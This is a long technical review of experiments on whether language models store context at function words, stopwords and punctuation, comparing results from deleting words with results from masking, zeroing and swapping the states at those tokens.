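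One experiment using ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on the intact images fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, while networks trained on the damaged images reached 63.53 per cent. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, so the test-time experiment alone would have greatly overstated how much the network needed those pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores, but this has no obvious counterpart in deleting words.

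### Usable information in distant text

Khandelwal and colleagues altered the context of their LSTMs only at test time. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, ran similar experiments on transformers but also altered the context during training. They used the GPT-2 architecture and trained every model from scratch on WikiText-103, about 103 million words of Wikipedia.

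Models received 512 tokens of distant text followed by up to 512 tokens of intact text, and were scored only on their predictions in the intact text. A separate model was trained for each alteration, such as keeping only the nouns, and its distant text was altered the same way in training and testing. Two more models provided upper and lower reference points, one with unaltered distant text and the other with no distant text.

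O'Connor and Andreas call the difference between these two models the usable information in the distant text. An alteration removes some share of it, which they call the ablated information:

$$\text{ablated information} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here *L* is the average prediction loss when the distant text is altered, complete or absent. A value of 0 means that the alteration did not change the loss, and a value of 1 means that it raised the loss as much as removing the distant text entirely.

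Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 3.00 with the full text, 3.04 without the distant text and 3.01 when only the distant text's nouns remain. The ablated information is 0.01 divided by 0.04, or 25 per cent. The corresponding perplexities are 20.1, 20.9 and 20.3, so losing a quarter of the usable information in the distant text raises perplexity by only 1 per cent.

O'Connor and Andreas measured how well models predict the first 256 tokens after the distant text (mid-range) and the next 256 (long range). At mid-range, reducing the distant text to nouns removed 20 per cent of the usable information, and reducing it to nouns and verbs removed 13 per cent. Reducing it to function words removed considerably more. At long range, a model with only the content words of the distant text predicted better than one with the full text.

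Word order mattered more than small words. Shuffling the words within each group of three, which moves no word by more than two places, removed 14 per cent of the usable information at mid-range and 41 per cent at long range. Shuffling all the words removed 41 per cent at mid-range and 84 per cent at long range.

O'Connor and Andreas then made the same alterations only at test time. They trained a model on intact text but sometimes replaced part of the distant text with padding (blank filler tokens), so that the model would be familiar with it. Deletions that had removed little or no usable information when the model was retrained now hurt predictions substantially. At long range, retraining therefore recovered the whole loss from deleting everything except content words. This confirms Khandelwal and colleagues' suspicion that a loss measured only at test time, as theirs was, can greatly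 exceed the information lost.

Deleting function words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suggest that the improvement comes from less overfitting, which is when a model learns details of its training text that don't help with new text. Their model's perplexity was about 11 per cent higher on new text than on its training text, and a context with fewer words gives a model less to memorise. When they filled the space left by deleted words with nouns and verbs from further back, usable information rose by 0.2 per cent at mid-range and fell by 0.6 per cent at long range. This fits the overfitting explanation but doesn't confirm it. Large models learn from far more text and seldom see it many times, so they might not benefit from the same deletion.

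These percentages are all shares of a small quantity, because extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4 per cent. An alteration that removed half of the usable information in the distant text would raise perplexity by about 2 per cent. Distant function words and punctuation could be essential to a few predictions and still barely affect the average. For example, if "not" appears 400 tokens before a question about whether a nurse gave a sedative, it may decide the answer but make no difference to the prediction of nearly every other word. O'Connor and Andreas warn that question answering or summarising might give very different results.

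Like Khandelwal and colleagues, O'Connor and Andreas count everything except content words as function words. In their example about a new company director, the deleted items include his age, the date of his appointment, every comma and both full stops. The result covers punctuation, but it can't separate the effect of the commas from that of the articles or numerals.

### What a retrained model can show about the original

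A retrained model is a different model from the one that failed at test time. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in ROAR and warn that accuracy may not fall if the removed input duplicates something that remains. They could detect this by removing more and more of the input until accuracy suddenly dropped.

A transformer trained without punctuation may learn to store context at nouns instead. Full recovery after retraining therefore doesn't show whether removing punctuation hurt the original model because the model stored context there or because the stripped text was unlike its training data.

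O'Connor and Andreas put a special separator token between the altered text and the intact text. It comes after all 512 distant tokens and before every word that the model has to predict, so a model could also learn to store context there. They added padding at the beginning to keep the number of tokens constant. These padding tokens can't store anything about the text that follows them, though they might absorb surplus attention. O'Connor and Andreas don't report whether their models used the separator to store context.

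Their results are good evidence that a small model can predict Wikipedia text nearly as well without distant function words and punctuation. They don't show that an ordinary model ignores those tokens, and the large loss at test time suggests that it doesn't. The conclusion is also limited because the text just before each prediction was left intact. At mid-range, this text averaged about 128 tokens, which usually include the whole current sentence.

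### Removing function words from all the training text

Function words matter more when the experiment removes them from nearby text too. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on several altered versions of Wikipedia and tested each model on a version of BLiMP altered in the same way. The function words were 116 determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. Pronouns and numerals stayed in the text.

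The table gives the share of sentence pairs in which the model ranked the grammatical sentence higher, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Function words in training and test text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Natural | 72.7 |
| Merged into five words, one for each grammatical class | 70.9 |
| Each replaced by ten invented words | 69.7 |
| Moved next to the word they depend on | 69.7 |
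| Chosen according to the following word | 67.4 |
| Chosen at random | 67.0 |
| None | 60.7 |

Without function words, the model lost 12 points, slightly more than half of its margin over guessing. Unfamiliar input can't explain this loss, because the model had never seen any other kind of text. The researchers had excluded test pairs that depended on a function word and pairs that became identical after the deletion, so the loss would probably have been greater on the full test.

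Much of the loss seems to come from missing information. Accuracy on irregular verb forms, such as choosing between "broke" and "broken", fell from 89.7 to 59.1 per cent. A model trained without "had" or "was" has little to learn the difference from. Accuracy on whether a word like "himself" matches the noun it refers to, which the deleted words do little to indicate, stayed at 94.8 per cent.

The model scored 6.3 points higher with random function words than with none, even though a random function word shows only that some function word belongs in that place. The random words may have helped by marking where phrases begin and end, or by giving the model extra positions in which to store or compute something, which is the memory role. The scores are compatible with either explanation.

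The test-time results in the same paper make the storage explanation somewhat less likely. When the researchers deleted function words only at test time, the model trained on natural text lost the most accuracy, and the models whose function words were random or depended only on the next word lost the least. If a model used function words mainly as spare positions, random ones should have worked about as well, and deleting them should have lowered accuracy about as much. However, the comparison is slightly unfair, because the models trained on random function words had less accuracy to lose.

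These results are compatible with O'Connor and Andreas's. BLiMP uses short sentences to test grammar, and function words supply many of the grammatical clues. O'Connor and Andreas left the grammar of nearby text intact and measured what the model gained from distant text. Neither experiment tested whether a model could remember a particular fact.

### Training without punctuation, or with too much

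The clearest control experiment on retraining without punctuation comes from parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018), in *Nightmare at test time*, tested five parsers on newspaper text. They also trained a version of one of them, the Uppsala parser, that ignored full stops and commas.

The table gives the percentage of words that the parser attached to the right word with the right grammatical label. The score excludes punctuation marks. The insertion rates are the chance of adding a comma and the chance of adding a full stop at each word.

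| Test text | Trained with punctuation | Trained without punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 91.8 | 89.8 |
| All punctuation removed | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| Extra marks, 1% each | 90.1 | 89.8 |
| Extra marks, 5% each | 85.1 | 89.8 |
| Extra marks, 10% each | 79.4 | 89.8 |

Removing punctuation at test time lowered the ordinary parser's score by 4.9 points. Retraining the parser without punctuation recovered 2.9 of these, so about three fifths of the loss came from its learned reliance on punctuation. The remaining 2.0 points presumably reflect information about sentence structure that punctuation provides and the words alone leave unclear.

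The retrained parser's score stayed constant because it doesn't receive the marks that the experimenters added or removed. It was also more robust than the other parsers on the altered newspaper text, but its advantage on real informal text was small. It scored 0.6 points lower than the ordinary version on one of four collections, 0.2 to 0.7 points higher on two others, and 2.2 points higher on a collection of football discussions.

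Two of the five parsers were older, non-neural designs, which have no token states in which to store context. Removing punctuation lowered their scores by 5.3 and 4.2 percentage points, about the same as for the three neural parsers, which lost between 4.5 and 5.4. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that neural parsers are more sensitive, but they compare relative increases in error, which look larger for parsers that made fewer errors to begin with. A model can evidently depend on punctuation just because it is a useful clue to grammar, even if it can't store context there.

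Retraining may work so well partly because a model can usually infer the missing punctuation from the words. Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation*, trained small versions of GPT-2, BERT and T5 to restore the capitals and eight kinds of punctuation mark stripped from about 300,000 financial news articles. The models reached F1 scores of 85 to 90 per cent, although these scores combine punctuation with capitals, which may be easier to restore.

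BERT and T5 can use the words on both sides of a gap, and GPT-2 received the whole stripped passage before it began to rewrite it. A model predicting the next word of stripped text has only the words before it. After reading "After the scan he", for example, it must predict the next word without knowing how the sentence continues. Without a comma to mark the end of a clause, it may be able to work out where the clause ended only after reading some of the next one.

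Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 17 other tasks, such as finding names and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Learning to restore punctuation improved results in only 9 of 51 combinations of model and task, and only two of these gains were statistically significant. The tasks used intact text, so the experiment isn't a control for retraining. The stripped input may not have caused the declines, because T5 also tended to get worse after ordinary training on the same articles.

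Training on text with added punctuation has had better results. In *AEDA*, Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) made additional training sentences by inserting full stops, commas and four other marks at random places. Each sentence received at least one mark and at most one for every three words. They tested small networks on five tasks, including sorting film reviews into positive and negative ones.

With 500 training sentences, adding 16 copies of each with punctuation marks inserted raised average accuracy from 75.0 to 78.2 per cent. With the full training sets, accuracy rose from 87.9 to 88.4 per cent. A rival technique that deletes, replaces and inserts words lowered accuracy on the full sets to 86.3 per cent. Karimi and colleagues attribute the difference to punctuation insertion preserving all the original words. They don't report results for unaltered copies, so some of the gain on small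 training sets may come from repeating the same sentences.

BERT's accuracy rose by only 0.66 points on film reviews and 0.2 points, or one question, on a set of 500 questions. Karimi and colleagues tested all their models on ordinary sentences, so they didn't measure whether the training would protect a model against the random punctuation in *ArithmAttack*. It probably would help, because a network can learn that randomly placed marks carry no information. But that wouldn't show how an ordinary model uses correctly placed commas.

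No published study seems to have trained a large language model from 2025 or 2026 on text without punctuation and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on punctuated text. Researchers have relied on small models or fine-tuning, probably because pretraining two large models would be expensive.

### Fine-tuning on sentences with missing words

Fine-tuning is a weaker form of the control because the model has already learned from large amounts of intact text. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, applied it to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, about 433,000 sentence pairs, after deleting all words of one class. For comparison, they also tried deleting the same words only at test time.

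BERT scored 83.7 per cent with intact sentences. The table gives the losses in percentage points and the share of the test-time loss recovered by fine-tuning on stripped sentences.

| Words deleted | Loss, test time only | Lasting loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 1.0 | 0.6 | 35% |
| Pronouns | 1.8 | 1.1 | 38% |
| Numerals | 2.0 | 1.9 | 8% |
| Determiners | 4.4 | 2.4 | 46% |
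| Adjectives | 9.1 | 7.3 | 20% |
| Verbs | 9.8 | 7.4 | 24% |
| Adverbs | 11.3 | 8.1 | 29% |
| Nouns | 13.9 | 10.4 | 26% |
| Everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 11.9 | 7.5 | 38% |

Fine-tuning recovered a larger share of the loss for determiners, pronouns and conjunctions than for any class of content words. This suggests that unfamiliar input accounts for more of the damage when these words are removed than when content words are. The share for conjunctions is uncertain because it depends on a difference of about a third of a point, and the paper gives no error bars.

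The lasting loss of 2.4 points from removing determiners may not come from "the" and "a". Determiners also include "no", "every" and "some", which often decide whether one sentence implies another. BERT was first trained on intact text, and fine-tuning may also have been too short for it to adapt fully to stripped text. In that case, some of the lasting loss still comes from unfamiliar input.

BERT still scored 73.4 per cent when trained and tested on text without nouns, although many of the sentence pairs no longer made sense. Talman and colleagues mainly wanted to show that models can do well on such benchmarks by using shortcuts, such as treating a negation as a sign of contradiction. A model that recovers its score after retraining may therefore have learned a new shortcut instead of recovering the meaning. If the score stays only slightly lower after retraining, the benchmark didn't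 require the deleted words, but the text may still have become unintelligible.

A follow-up by Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, shows that the result depends heavily on the task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on eight tasks without determiners. On seven of the tasks, the lasting loss was between 0 and 1.9 points. On the eighth, CoLA, it was about 10 points on a 100-point correlation scale. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. Sentences without articles usually aren't, so the deletion erased the difference between acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the model had to detect.

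Deleting words from some of the training text seems to do no harm if the intact version is also included. In 2021, Talman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the original MNLI sentences together with eight stripped copies. Its accuracy on intact sentences was 84.1 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent after fine-tuning on the original sentences alone. Because this model was trained on both kinds of text, testing it on stripped text would be an easy way to reduce the effect of distribution shift, but the paper reports its accuracy only on intact sentences.

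### Stopwords in models that only count words

Some models have no token states, so stopwords can't store context in them. In *Stop Removing Stopwords*, Dickinson (2026) studied classifiers that count the words and short phrases in a document, give more weight to those that are rare in other documents, and add up a learned score for each. Legal scholars still use these classifiers because it is easy to see which phrases affected the result. Many scholars remove stopwords first, assuming they carry no useful signal.

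Dickinson trained the classifiers on opinions of the US Supreme Court. One task was to tell whether a decision was liberal or conservative, and the other whether it rested on constitutional law. With all words included, the F1 scores were about 0.68 on the first task and 0.92 on the second. For each task, he then removed the stopwords on each of three common lists, with two settings for the length of phrases, and retrained the classifier each time. All twelve retrained classifiers did worse than the ones that kept every word, though the twelve results overlap too much to count as independent evidence.

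He also tried to find a better list by experiment. For each task, he deleted each of about 18,500 words in turn, retrained the classifier and noted whether its score improved. Deleting the most promising words together changed the score on new opinions by +0.0023 for ideology (95 per cent confidence interval −0.0124 to +0.0170) and +0.0001 for constitutional law (−0.0082 to +0.0085). Both intervals include zero, so this list made no detectable difference.

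Removing the words on the common stopword lists still reduced performance after retraining, even though no memory was involved. In a classifier of this kind, a stopword can matter on its own or because it distinguishes one phrase from another. For example, the US Constitution has a Privileges and Immunities Clause and a separate Privileges or Immunities Clause, and removing "and" and "or" turns both into "privileges immunities clause".

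## Keeping the text and blocking what the model stores at these tokens

Nearly all the experiments so far changed the text that a model read. A more direct test of whether these tokens serve as memory leaves the text intact and either blocks later tokens from attending to the model's states at chosen tokens or changes those states. Missing words and odd-looking prose then can't explain a drop in performance.

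Even when the text is kept, the loss of an attention sink could explain a drop in performance. The three interventions in this section differ mainly in how well they rule out this explanation. Masking hides a token's state, zeroing sets it to zero, and interchange replaces it with a state from another text.

### How a mask works

Attention masking hides a token by forcing its attention weight to zero. If *s<sub>i,j</sub>* is the score for how well positions *i* and *j* match, and *M<sub>i,j</sub>* is 1 when position *i* may read position *j* and 0 when it may not, the weight is

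$$a_{i,j} = \frac{M_{i,j}\, e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} M_{i,k}\, e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

The attention weights still add up to one, so hiding one token raises the weights of the others. For example, if a head normally puts 40 per cent of its attention on a comma, hiding the comma increases every other weight by two thirds. Accuracy could fall because the head has lost a summary stored at the comma, or only because it has lost an attention sink.

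### Reading worked examples through their stopwords

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, used masks to find out which parts of a prompt a model reads when it learns a task from worked examples. Each prompt began with an instruction, such as to sort news articles into four categories, followed by four solved examples and an unsolved test item in the same format. In the solved examples, the text came after a heading such as "Article:" and its category after "Answer:". The six tasks included sorting texts by topic, judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence implies another.

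The tokens in the examples fell into three types. Template tokens were the headings and line breaks, stopwords were a short list of small words and punctuation marks, and content was everything else in the example texts. The model first processed the examples normally, so each token could attend to all earlier ones. The mask then stopped the test item from attending to some of the resulting states. The test item could always attend to the instruction and the category names in the examples.

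This mask is narrow enough to be informative because the model could still use a comma to interpret the sentence when processing the rest of each example.

The table shows the average percentage accuracy over the six tasks. In the three middle columns, the test item's tokens could attend to only one type of token from the examples, plus the category names.

| Model | No examples | Content only | Stopwords only | Template only | Everything |
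|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 19.5 | 34.3 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama 7B | 25.6 | 41.2 | 56.7 | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| Llama 13B | 19.0 | 38.0 | 55.4 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama 33B | 54.6 | 47.9 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.0 | 37.9 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.3 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 49.5 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

Models with access to only the stopwords scored 10 to 36 points higher than models without examples, and 16 to 28 points higher than models with access to only the content. Yet the Llama prompts averaged about 220 content tokens and only 45 stopwords. Gemma 3 4B, the newest model in the study, showed the same pattern on three of the tasks, scoring 80.4 per cent with only the stopwords and 18.0 per cent with only the content.

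These gaps reflect more than stored information. The prompts without examples presumably also lacked the category names, so the gain over them includes whatever those names contribute. Some of the lowest scores suggest that the model failed to answer in the right form. With only content visible, Llama 2 7B scored 0.9 per cent on news articles, where guessing among the four categories would give about 25 per cent, so it was probably not naming a category at all.

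Stopwords may therefore help mainly by conveying what kind of answer the task requires. The model's state at a comma in the third example can draw on the first two examples and their answers, so it could store this information. The stored information can be quite general, because the model has the full test item as input and doesn't need the content of the earlier examples. A model that stored only the form of the task at its stopwords could do well here and still fail to retain details such as whether the nurse gave a sedative.

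### Hiding equal numbers of states

Bai and colleagues also controlled for the number of states left unmasked, much as matched random deletion controls for the number of words deleted. They let the test item attend to a fixed number of states, drawn at random either from one type of token or from the whole prompt. The table gives average accuracy (%) over the six tasks.

| Source of the visible states | Llama 2 7B, 10 states | Llama 2 7B, 40 states | Mistral 7B, 10 states | Mistral 7B, 40 states |
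|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 44.7 | 54.4 | 67.6 | 74.2 |
| Content | 43.4 | 48.4 | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Stopwords | 53.4 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| Template | 57.2 | 66.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 |

When the model could see equal numbers of states, accuracy was 3 to 12 points higher with stopword states than with states from the whole prompt, which were mostly from content words. This is good evidence that a typical stopword state is more useful to the model than a typical content state. A missing attention sink is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the first token is the strongest sink in most heads, and the instruction stayed visible, apparently along with the marker that opens the text.

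One limitation is that Bai and colleagues counted as stopwords only small words and marks that also occur in the instruction. For news articles, these were "the", "into", "of", "and", the comma, the full stop and the line break. However, the result doesn't seem to depend on this short list. When they repeated the main experiment with NLTK's whole list plus punctuation, models that could read only the stopwords scored within about three points of their earlier averages.

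### Hidden stopwords and deleted stopwords

A state can be useful without being necessary, because the same information may be available elsewhere. To test whether a state is necessary, Bai and colleagues hid one type of token and left the rest visible. In a separate experiment, they deleted the same type of token from the examples, so no other token could read it either. They apparently left the test item intact. The table compares average accuracy (%) in the two experiments.

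| Condition | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 58.0 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Stopwords and all line breaks hidden | 48.1 | 65.7 | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| Stopwords hidden, line breaks visible | 58.2 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 80.6 |
| Stopwords deleted | 58.3 | 74.4 | 70.5 | 80.9 |
| Content hidden | 57.1 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 80.1 |
| Content deleted | 44.3 | 54.9 | 65.1 | 70.4 |

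In the main version of the experiment, hiding the stopwords cost between 0.8 and 9.9 points across the seven models. But the line break counted as a stopword as well as a template token, and it accounts for most of this loss. When the line breaks stayed visible, hiding the other stopwords cost at most one point in any model. (The caption of the table with these results describes the line breaks as hidden, but the accompanying text describes them as visible, and the higher scores fit the text.)

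The line break after an example is a natural place to store a summary of it. It also separates the examples, and models did well with line breaks as separators in the prompt format experiments. The loss could therefore come from missing information or from a less recognisable format. Either way, we can infer little from it about commas, articles or prepositions, which the models evidently didn't need to read directly.

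Comparing hidden stopwords with deleted ones should help to distinguish the memory role from distribution shift. If distribution shift causes the loss, deletion should reduce performance more, because only deletion makes the examples look odd. If the model uses stopwords as memory, hiding them should reduce performance at least as much as deleting them. After deletion, the model can store information at the remaining tokens, but with hiding, it has already stored some at tokens the test item can't attend to.

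When line breaks stayed visible, neither hiding nor deleting stopwords changed the average by more than a point, so neither explanation has a loss to account for. This comparison is fairer than the main experiment, in which OpenLlama scored 48.1 per cent with stopwords hidden and 58.3 per cent with them deleted. That gap seems to fit the memory role, but the examples with deleted stopwords probably kept their line breaks, since Bai and colleagues say they kept the line breaks when they deleted the headings.

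This is compatible with the drop of more than five points after stopword deletion in *LLM-Microscope*. Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted stopwords from the questions themselves, possibly including words such as "not", whereas Bai and colleagues removed a few harmless words from the examples and left the test item intact.

By contrast, hiding content words lowered accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, while deleting them lowered it by 5 to 20 points. Bai and colleagues conclude that information from the content words had reached the states of other tokens before the mask hid the words. This is probably right, because the models performed almost normally without direct access to the content words.

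The model may have stored the information at the category names rather than the punctuation, though. These names also stayed visible, and each comes at the end of an example, where the model can store information from everything before it. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which the model gathered information from the examples at such names. Some of the gap between hiding and deleting could also come from distribution shift, because deleting an example's content words leaves little more than "the, of and." followed by a category, which is much stranger than an example with a few articles missing.

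Hiding the template tokens seemed to lower scores the most, by 23 to 38 points, but these figures are doubtful. In five of the seven models, the scores on three tasks were within 0.1 points of the scores with only the content visible, although the stopwords were supposed to be visible to the test item as well. Either the stopwords made no difference once the content was visible, or the mask hid them by mistake. Hiding the headings but not the line breaks lowered scores by 2 to 18 points.

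### Headings made of random letters

Headings such as "Article:" have meanings, so their importance alone doesn't show that models store context at meaningless tokens. Bai and colleagues replaced the headings with strings of random letters, using the same strings in every example. Average accuracy fell from 81.6 to 68.2 per cent for Llama 33B and from 74.8 to 15.5 per cent for Llama 7B. When each example had new random strings, accuracy fell further, to 64.2 per cent for Llama 33B and 11.6 per cent for Llama 7B.

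The models evidently need more than an extra position in the right place. But random letters also split into many unfamiliar tokens, so distribution shift could explain much of this damage. A test with ordinary words reduces this problem. Mistral scored 55.4 per cent on three tasks when every text followed the heading "dog" and every category followed "cat", but 15.3 per cent when each example used a new pair of unrelated words. The words were familiar in both cases, so repetition seems to help.

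A masking test on prompts with a single example tests storage more directly. The test item could attend to the category name and either the whole random headings or just their colons. Llama 13B scored 35.5 per cent with the whole headings and 22.7 per cent with just the colons, while Llama 33B scored 54.5 and 44.8 per cent. The random letters had no useful meaning, so their states probably held information about the example or its layout. However, the whole headings also left more states visible, so some of the benefit could come from having more places to put attention.

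### Setting states to zero

Zeroing erases the vector at a token, whereas masking only stops later tokens from attending to it. The experimenter replaces the vector with zeros after one layer and then runs the remaining layers. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, did this to full stops and question marks in GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion.

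The models answered questions from RuleTaker, a collection of short logic problems. In a typical problem, the model receives the fact that Harry is tall and the rule that tall people are round, then judges whether the statement "Harry is round" is true, false or unknown. The original models scored between 27 and 45 per cent, so Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned them on the task, which raised their accuracy to between 93 and 96 per cent.

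At each layer, zeroing only the punctuation states showed whether they were necessary for the right answer, and zeroing all the other states showed whether the punctuation states were sufficient. Running both tests is useful because later parts of a network can compensate for a missing state and hide its importance.

Full stops and question marks together were both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and in none of Gemma's. In GPT-2, they were sufficient in layers 7 to 11, counting from zero, which means the model could still answer correctly when the states of all the words were removed at one of these layers.

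The question mark's position at or near the end of the prompt may explain this result. To answer there, the model has to move the relevant information to the end of the prompt before the last layer. In GPT-2, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in each of the last five layers. That would happen if the model had finished moving the information by then, and any token in the same position might have worked as well.

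The results for full stops are more relevant to storage, since these come in the middle of the text. In GPT-2, zeroing the full stops lowered accuracy sharply in layers 0 to 4, but keeping only the full stops wasn't enough to preserve accuracy until layer 7. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information passes from the full stops to the question mark at about that layer. The model may store each fact at its full stop, but it may also use full stops to tell where one fact ends and the next begins, and zeroing them would disrupt either process.

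The necessity tests also lack a comparison with other tokens. If zeroing the same number of nouns lowered accuracy as much, the full stops would be no more important than ordinary words. The tests also used fine-tuned models. RuleTaker problems consist largely of short sentences ending in full stops, so fine-tuning could have taught GPT-2 to use them more than it had before.

### Replacing one full stop's state with another's

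Interchange intervention comes closest to distinguishing stored content from an attention sink. It replaces the state at a token with the state the model computed at the corresponding token of another text. In the nurse example, an experimenter could replace the state at the full stop after "sedative" with the state from a text in which the nurse did give the drug, then ask the model whether the patient had received it.

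If the full stop is only a sink, it should work equally well with the borrowed state. The answer should change to "yes" only if the state represents what the nurse did and later tokens use that information. Brauer and colleagues used the same logic when they copied states between rows of dots.

Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop of a RuleTaker problem with the state from another text. If the original text began "Dave is nice." and the other began "Ben is purple.", they asked whether Ben was purple and counted a success when the model's answer matched the other text. In GPT-2, the swap succeeded most often at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the success rate stayed just above 20 per cent in the early layers, jumped to about 60 per cent at layer 4 and then fell back to 20 per cent. In Gemma, the swap had a negligible effect at every layer.

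They also swapped the states of the whole first sentence except its full stop. Success was high at the first layers and then dropped. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the drop came at about the layer where swapping the full stop's state worked best. This suggests that the first few layers copy the sentence's content to its full stop, and later tokens then read it there. Swapping the full stop's state would work best after it has collected the content and before later tokens have read it.

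This is the best evidence in these experiments that an ordinary full stop can store a fact, but only for two small fine-tuned models. Some questions tested whether the model had lost the original fact, so "unknown" could count as correct. A model could give that answer because the swap had damaged its representation of the text, even if it had read nothing from the borrowed state. Questions that expect a new fact, such as Ben being purple, are much more convincing, but the published success rates don't separate the two kinds.

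The experiment can't identify why the results differ between models, because the three models vary in so many ways. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with short context windows may rely more on early summaries at punctuation, and they describe GPT-2 as having the shortest window and Gemma the longest. But their comparison table lists a window of about 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma, so Gemma's isn't the longest. They mention that Gemma was trained partly to imitate a larger model. They also retrained all of GPT-2's weights but made only small adjustments to the other two models.

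### Sentiment stored at commas

Another way to avoid confusing storage with a sink is to remove only one kind of information from a token's state. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction in the space of token states captures most of how models represent whether a text is positive or negative. States from positive text lie toward one end of this direction and those from negative text toward the other.

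If *u* is a vector of length one along this direction, the simplest way to erase sentiment from a state *x* is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

The second term is the part of the state that lies along *u*. Subtracting it leaves the rest of the state unchanged, including whatever makes the token attract attention. If a comma mattered only as a sink, erasing its sentiment should do little harm.

Tigges and colleagues tested this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of one-sentence film reviews. Erasing sentiment from every token removed 76 per cent of the accuracy above chance, and erasing it only at the commas removed 36 per cent. The model apparently relied on the commas for a substantial part of its judgement, even though it could still have read the sentiment from the words that expressed the opinion.

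General damage is an unlikely explanation. Swapping states between positive and negative phrases along the best sentiment direction changed the verdict of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters in 53.5 per cent of cases, while swapping along a random direction changed it in only 0.6 per cent. A small change to a state is evidently not disruptive in itself, at least when it is unrelated to sentiment.

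This is stronger evidence that models store information at commas than any of the deletion results, but the information is very simple. A review's sentiment is a single quantity that builds up over the sentence, which makes it easier to summarise in one place than who gave what to whom. The reviews are also short, so this result doesn't show that commas carry details across thousands of tokens.

Models also gather sentiment at tokens other than commas. In a simpler experiment, Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 invented reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", followed by "Conclusion: This movie is", and traced its answer to nine attention heads. Some heads copied the sentiment of "horrible" and "hated" to the last "movie", and others read it there when the model chose the next word. The researchers call this the summarization motif, and they found it at names as well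 as at punctuation. The common feature of these tokens may be their position after the relevant words rather than a lack of meaning.

### Keeping little except the separators

If models summarise each stretch of text at the mark that ends it, they should be able to discard most of the vectors they store at other tokens. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to save memory. While a model writes, it normally keeps vectors from every earlier token in a store called the KV cache, which grows with the text. SepLLM keeps only those from the first few tokens, the most recent tokens and the separators, such as commas, full stops and line breaks.

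Attention patterns led Chen and colleagues to this design. In a maths problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave separators more attention than nouns or verbs, and they inferred that the separators held the content of the segments before them. High attention alone doesn't support that inference, because it is equally typical of an attention sink. The system's performance is better evidence. Without further training, the system more than halved the cache of Llama-3-8B on GSM8K problems and kept accuracy comparable.

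The first tokens stayed in the cache, so the model still had its main attention sink. But the separators may not have held everything else the model needed, because recent tokens stayed too, and these may well have included the whole problem the model was solving. The distant text would then be mostly worked examples, whose content states Bai and colleagues could hide with little effect on performance.

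StreamingLLM, an older system, keeps only the first and the most recent tokens. Chen and colleagues report that it does worse than a full transformer, so some record of the text in between is useful. Comparing SepLLM with a system that keeps the same number of states at fixed intervals, such as every tenth token, would test whether that record has to be at separators. If the two did equally well, models would need only a sample of the distant states, and it would not matter whether the sampled tokens were nouns or commas. SepLLM would do clearly better only if separators held a disproportionate share of the information that the model uses.

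### Masks and zeros as unfamiliar input

Interventions can also cause a distribution shift inside the model. Ordinary text never gives a token a state of all zeros, and a model trained with full attention was never trained with commas masked. A drop in accuracy may therefore mean only that the later layers received inputs unlike any in training.

This objection applies much more to losses than to successes. If a model still answers correctly after an intervention, the unfamiliar conditions evidently didn't prevent it from doing so. Bai and colleagues' high scores with only stopwords and category names visible are therefore more informative than the losses from hiding stopwords. Similarly, GPT-2's success in layer 7 with only the full stops left is more informative than its failures after Chauhan and colleagues zeroed the full stops in earlier layers.

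A control for losses has to disturb the model as much as hiding the punctuation does. Hiding an equal number of other states helps but isn't quite enough, because hiding a token that receives 20 per cent of a head's attention disrupts the head more than hiding one that receives 1 per cent, and punctuation often receives a lot. An experimenter could instead choose sets of commas and nouns that receive equal attention, hide one set at a time and compare the losses. If hiding the commas caused a larger loss, the difference would be hard to attribute to the size of the disturbance.

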